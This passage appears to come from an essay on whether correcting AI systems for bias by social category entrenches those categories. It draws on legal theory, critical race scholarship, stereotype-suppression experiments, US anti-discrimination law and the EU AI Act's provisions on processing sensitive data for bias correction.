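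Most debiasing instructions target conditioning because it is easy to describe and easy to test by swapping the group and checking whether the answer changes. This test can't distinguish the third row from the fourth, so an instruction written to pass it can also suppress relevant differences. In January 2025, for example, Wang and colleagues asked Gemini to cast the last emperor of China without relying on stereotypes, and its suggestions included Benedict Cumberbatch.

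Sometimes a system can avoid choosing between groups. The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" doesn't reveal the doctor's gender, but an English translation usually needs "he" or "she". Wang and colleagues point to Google Translate, which has offered both versions. The output then names both genders and leaves the choice to the user, who may know which doctor is meant.

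## Does correcting by category strengthen the category in society and law?

A corrected hiring program may treat men and women alike while the people who run it begin to see applicants as members of two groups. The debate about this risk began with schools and welfare offices, long before anyone corrected a language model.

### The dilemma of difference

The American legal scholar Martha Minow examined this problem in bilingual and special education in *Learning to Live With the Dilemma of Difference* (1985). Teaching Spanish-speaking children in a separate class marks them as different, and other children may look down on them for it. If the school puts them in the ordinary English class instead, it treats everyone alike, but they may fall behind, which also marks them as different.

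Minow's later book, *Making All the Difference* (1990), argues more generally that an institution can renew the stigma of a difference by ignoring it as well as by drawing attention to it. Ignoring a difference isn't neutral if the people who designed the institution had only some groups in mind. The ordinary class, for example, suits English speakers because somebody designed it for them. Minow's claim leaves open how often each approach renews stigma.

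The philosopher Nancy Fraser (1995), in *From Redistribution to Recognition*, asks which remedies strengthen group divisions. She calls remedies affirmative if they correct unequal outcomes but leave the causes in place, and transformative if they change the causes. Her main example of an affirmative remedy is welfare aimed at the poor. Because the causes of poverty remain, the state has to pay again and again, and the recipients come to look like people who always need more. Eventually they may even seem privileged. A policy based on everyone's equal worth can therefore create a new stigma. *Equality, Identity and Social Justice*, an essay on the same distinction, also counts affirmative action as an affirmative remedy.

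The five-point shifts in the hiring example fit this description. If next year's applicants have the same gap, the developer has to shift the scores again, and staff may come to think of group B as the people who need extra points. But if the gap comes from a 20-point deduction for listing a women's college, the developer can delete the deduction, and then nobody needs to know an applicant's gender. Deleting it changes the model but not the job market that the model learned from.

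Fraser offers a theory of how stigma arises but doesn't measure it. She also concedes that the two kinds of remedy can be hard to tell apart in practice. Queer theory aims to dissolve the division between gay and straight, but its supporters first have to mobilise people as "queers", which may strengthen group feeling for a while. Deleting the deduction has a similar drawback, since somebody had to sort CVs by gender to find it.

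### Looking for segregation instead of race

*Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2018) restates the dilemma for system designers. A system that ignores race learns and reproduces society's racial inequality, but one that uses racial labels treats race as a fixed personal trait rather than a rank that governments and other people assigned.

Their history of the US census shows how powerful an official category can become. The census counted "mulattoes" in 1870 and 1880 and added "quadroons" in 1890. It dropped both in 1900, brought "mulatto" back in 1910 and 1920, and then dropped it permanently. From 1930, a person with any African ancestry counted as "Negro". Government agencies and markets enforced this rule, and people of mixed descent eventually came to accept it. But at that time, racial classification decided whom people could marry in much of the country.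 A fairness correction attaches much milder consequences to a label, so it could have far less effect on how people see themselves.

Benthall and Haynes see race as a cycle. People assign others to races and live, study and work apart from them. The separated groups get unequal opportunities, and the unequal results seem to confirm that the races differ. The proposed way out is to find the separated groups without using racial labels:

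1. Record traits that lead people to assign a race, such as appearance, social class and national origin.
2. Add up these traits for each neighbourhood.
3. Find the weighted combination of traits that varies most between neighbourhoods, known as the first principal component.
4. Score each person on this combination and split people into groups at a cut-off.

A developer can then use these groups instead of racial ones, for example to impose demographic parity. A second version compares pairs of people connected in a social network rather than comparing neighbourhoods.

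A small example shows what the method would find. Suppose a city has four neighbourhoods of equal size and the developer records two traits.

| Neighbourhood | Dark skin | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 70% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 10% | 30% |

The combination that varies most gives dark skin a weight of 0.81 and low income a weight of 0.58. A person with both traits scores 1.39, one with only dark skin 0.81, one with only a low income 0.58, and one with neither zero. A cut-off at the average score, 0.70, puts everyone with dark skin in one group and everyone else in the other, whatever their income. If the values in the two columns were swapped, the same procedure would sort people by income.

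The method avoids racial labels but still finds racial groups wherever a city is divided by race. Race also enters through the traits, which Benthall and Haynes chose because people use them to assign race. Their proposed test depends on race too, since it checks whether the new groups match existing racial labels. If the groups match, the category has returned under another name. Otherwise, critics can object that the system fails to address racial inequality, although Benthall and Haynes say that a mismatch might also reveal a form of discrimination nobody had recognised.

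One advantage of the new groups over fixed labels is that they follow the current pattern of segregation. If the neighbourhoods became racially mixed, skin colour would lose its weight. But some combination of traits always varies most, even if only slightly, so the method would keep dividing people even in a well-integrated city unless the developer set a minimum level of variation.

Benthall and Haynes did not build the system, so nobody knows whether its users would think less in terms of race. One of their examples suggests that users would not. Facebook let advertisers select people by "ethnic affinity", which it inferred from the pages and posts those people engaged with, and insisted that this was not race. The news organisation ProPublica found that advertisers could use the feature to hide housing advertisements from Black, Hispanic and Asian users.

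Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, agree about the problem but call replacing race with race-like groups a "grave error". Race affects people's lives even though societies invented it, and groups based on housing may miss how race works in courts or workplaces. They also expect people to read the new groups as races, just as customers of DNA tests treat genetic ancestry as race despite warnings from genomics researchers.

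### Traits in place of racial labels

*Position: The Categorization of Race in ML is a Flawed Premise*, a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, goes further and recommends dropping racial categories as variables. Labels such as White, Black and Asian come from the US census. They hide people of mixed race and are a poor fit for Europe, where they are less common. The paper recommends that developers instead work with affected communities to identify the traits that drive discrimination in each setting, such as skin tone, facial features, language or nationality.

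This works best where the trait directly causes the problem. Face recognition systems respond to skin, and Buolamwini and Gebru sorted faces by skin tone when they tested such systems in *Gender Shades*, partly because racial labels are unstable. But a language model that reads a CV has no image of the applicant's skin. When Karvonen and Marks found unequal interview rates, the models were responding to names and alumni networks that suggested a race. Sorting applicants by skin tone or language could have missed the gap.

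The main reply to such proposals is that nobody can measure a racial disparity without some record of race. Hanna and colleagues accept this, although they criticise the categories themselves. They worry about labels of unknown origin. The best-known dispute in algorithmic fairness, over the COMPAS court records, relied on racial labels from a Florida sheriff's office. One of the ProPublica journalists who analysed the records told Hanna and colleagues that he didn't know how the office had classified people. A person's recorded race can even differ between files in the same jurisdiction.

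Benthall and Haynes have a more modest proposal, which is to store with each racial label who assigned it, when, and in what circumstances. Developers could still measure racial disparities, and anyone using the data would see that the label records somebody's judgment. This seems easier to defend than using new groups or no groups at all.

*Identities are not Interchangeable* (Angelina Wang, 2025) describes how fairness research can also misuse categories by treating them as interchangeable. One benchmark took stereotypes such as "women should not be in science" and applied each to every group. It therefore counted the claim that Asians should not be in science as a stereotype, although the actual stereotype is closer to the opposite. A developer who used such sentences to correct a model would be correcting associations that few people hold.

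### How people react to corrections

The idea that suppressing a stereotype makes it stronger comes from psychology. In *Out of Mind but Back in Sight*, Macrae, Bodenhausen and colleagues (1994) showed volunteers a photograph of a skinhead and asked them to describe a typical day in his life. Volunteers told to avoid stereotypes wrote less stereotyped descriptions, but when they described a second skinhead without this instruction, they relied on stereotypes more than the other volunteers did. In another experiment, people who had suppressed the stereotype sat further from a skinhead's belongings than people who had not. The proposed explanation is that a person who tries to avoid a thought has to keep watching for it, which keeps it active.

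The experiments were small and tested stereotypes of skinheads, whom few people feel obliged to think well of, so the effect may be weaker for race or gender. The effect also concerns people who suppress a stereotype themselves. A recruiter told to ignore gender is in a similar position, but someone who only reads a model's corrected answer is not.

*From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* (Kiritchenko, Kerkhof and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,247 participants in the United States each read ten short exchanges in the style of social media. A control group saw only harmless topics, such as hiking. For everyone else, five of the exchanges opened with a stereotype, such as that women are bad at science. The reply to the stereotype was a neutral remark, a statement that anyone can have the trait, or a contrary fact. ChatGPT wrote the replies.

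Participants then took an implicit association test, in which they sorted words with two keys. Women's names and family words first shared one key, and men's names and career words shared the other. The pairing was then reversed. The more the reversal slows people down, the stronger their association between women and family.

Across all participants, the four groups did not differ significantly in their associations, although those who saw the corrective replies rated their effectiveness at 63 or 64 out of 100. Among people over 35, those who read contrary facts had weaker associations than the control group, a result that chance would produce about 1% of the time. Among younger people, by contrast, those who read contrary facts had the strongest associations of the four groups. The rise was clearest in young women.

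The result for young women is weak evidence of a backlash. The paper calls it significant at a p-value of 0.09, but the usual threshold is 0.05. Comparing three conditions with the control across two sexes and two age groups gives 12 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one result that strong. Everyone who read a correction also first read the stereotype it answered, while the control group never saw a stereotype. Younger people who saw stereotypes with neutral replies also had stronger associations than the control group, so the stereotypes themselves may have caused much of the rise.

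The relevant comparison depends on the use. On a social network, the stereotype is already present, so the relevant comparison is between a correction and a neutral reply. When a model mentions a stereotype only to reject it, in a text that would otherwise have contained none, the relevant comparison is with the control group.

A second measure showed a similar pattern among younger people. Participants saw a list of statements and reported only how many they agreed with. Half of them saw an extra statement, such as that women are better caretakers than men. The difference between the two halves' averages estimates the share who agreed with the extra statement, without revealing any individual's answer. Younger participants showed almost no bias in the control group or after neutral replies, but showed more after either kind of correction. These estimates are rough because each one compares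 two sets of fewer than 80 younger people.

Earlier studies that Kiritchenko and colleagues review also have mixed results. Lai and colleagues compared 17 ways to reduce implicit racial preferences and found that counterexamples to a stereotype were among the most effective. But when Rudman and Phelan had women read biographies of people in untraditional roles, such as a female surgeon, the women afterwards saw themselves less as leaders and were less interested in traditionally male jobs. None of these studies followed people who worked with a corrected decision system or received its decisions, although the fear that correction strengthens categories is mostly about its effects on those people.

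### When awareness of race is discrimination in American law

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that disadvantages a group without enough justification. A developer who uses race to reduce a disparate impact may therefore face a disparate treatment claim from people in another group.

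Some scholars have defended such corrections as affirmative action, which courts allow only with a strong justification. Pauline Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, argues that this defence concedes too much, and that we should first ask whether the correction discriminates against anyone. Removing an arbitrary obstacle doesn't give preference to the people it held back. Employers routinely collect data on race, and courts have allowed them to recruit more widely to diversify their applicants.

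Kim adds that a correction has no single correct model to depart from, because many models predict equally well but disagree about individuals. A white applicant who would have been hired under one of them had no right to that model, so replacing it doesn't violate his rights. The argument is strongest while a developer is still building the model and weaker once people have received their results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion exam because too few Black firefighters had scored well enough.

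For Kim, whether a correction is lawful depends on how it uses race. Repairing unrepresentative data or redefining what the model predicts is often not disparate treatment. Some other methods are probably unlawful, and the law is unclear on the rest, which include some models that receive race when they make predictions. By this reasoning, an employer could delete the deduction for a women's college. The five-point shifts may be illegal, however, because federal law has expressly forbidden employers since 1991 to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different pass marks, on the basis of race or sex. If a model's score counts as such a test, the separate thresholds that Lipton and colleagues proved most accurate are illegal in American hiring.

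The legal climate became more hostile to racial categories after Kim wrote. In 2023, the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. In April 2025, an executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The order could not repeal the statutes behind those rules, but it gave companies less reason to look for disparities, and they still risked disparate-treatment claims.

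Another order, in July 2025, limited federal purchases of language models to those that meet principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It cited a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures in images as an example of what it opposed, a description that matches the Gemini episode. The order thus used a correction meant to make race matter less to justify new rules about how models handle race. This is some of the clearest evidence that a correction can give a category political force, although one notorious failure is weak evidence about corrections that work.

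The law also varies by characteristic. Wang notes that American courts apply their strictest standard of review to the use of race and a less demanding one to gender. A public body might therefore lawfully use a correction for gender that it could not use for race.

### Who decides what counts as a proxy

A developer who wants to avoid using race has to remove its proxies, but the law has no settled definition of a proxy. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, in the *California Law Review*, finds that courts have treated location and ancestry as proxies for race but have refused to do so for some hairstyles closely associated with Black people. Statistics don't settle the definition either. Online purchases may predict race better than a postcode does, so a developer relying on intuition would remove the postcode and keep the purchases, while one relying on correlation might do the opposite.

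The article's deeper objection is that proxies helped define race in the first place. In the 1920s, Bhagat Singh Thind, an immigrant from India, applied for US citizenship, which was then open only to white people and people of African descent. A federal court asked the Supreme Court whether "a high-caste Hindu, of full Indian blood", born in Punjab, was white. The question drew on caste, religion, ancestry and birthplace, and the Court answered no. A method meant to remove the racial part of every other feature relies on the assumption that race exists separately from those features.

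A statistician can still usefully report how well each feature predicts recorded race. But a lender can't decide from that number whether it is acceptable to use income, which is relevant to a loan and correlated with race. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* argues that this is a political choice, and that developers now make it with little supervision. By deciding which features count as racial, developers can also create new classes of people who get different treatment. Benthall and Haynes's race-like groups would be one example, even though the groups have a benign purpose.

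Checking features one at a time also misses the effect of combining them. The best group-blind rule under parity can estimate each person's group from many features that look harmless individually.

### Permission to use sensitive data in Europe

European law restricts the use of data about people's group membership more than it restricts the correction itself. Data protection rules forbid organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so a developer doesn't need an exception to check for bias between men and women.

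The EU's AI Act of 2024 created an exception for bias correction, but only for providers of high-risk systems, the companies that develop them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved this exception from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a and extended it to providers of other AI systems and models, and to deployers, the organisations that use them. The change entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The regulation's preamble describes bias correction as a substantial public interest and gives the example of how tools that assess applications for public permits can exclude certain groups from services.

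The use of the data must be strictly necessary. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies had asked for this limit and for a clearly defined scope, as the National Law Review reported. An organisation also has to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and strong security measures such as pseudonymisation protect the data.
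- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

These conditions suit some corrections better than others. A developer can delete the group labels after fitting an eraser such as LEACE. But separate thresholds for each group need a label for every new applicant, so it is hard to see how an organisation using them could meet the deletion rule. Even with an eraser, a developer who has deleted the labels has to collect them again to detect any bias that later training brings back. The ban on sharing may also keep outside auditors from checking the result.

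Article 4a permits organisations to process data, but discrimination law still determines whether they may then treat people differently by group. The article also does not require the newly covered organisations to look for bias.

The permission is of little use where nobody has recorded the group. A European employer that wants to test a hiring model for racial bias may have no racial labels, and would have to ask applicants for their race or guess it. The correction would then introduce a racial classification into an organisation that had none. The deletion rule would later remove the labels, but any applicants who were asked would still have had that experience.
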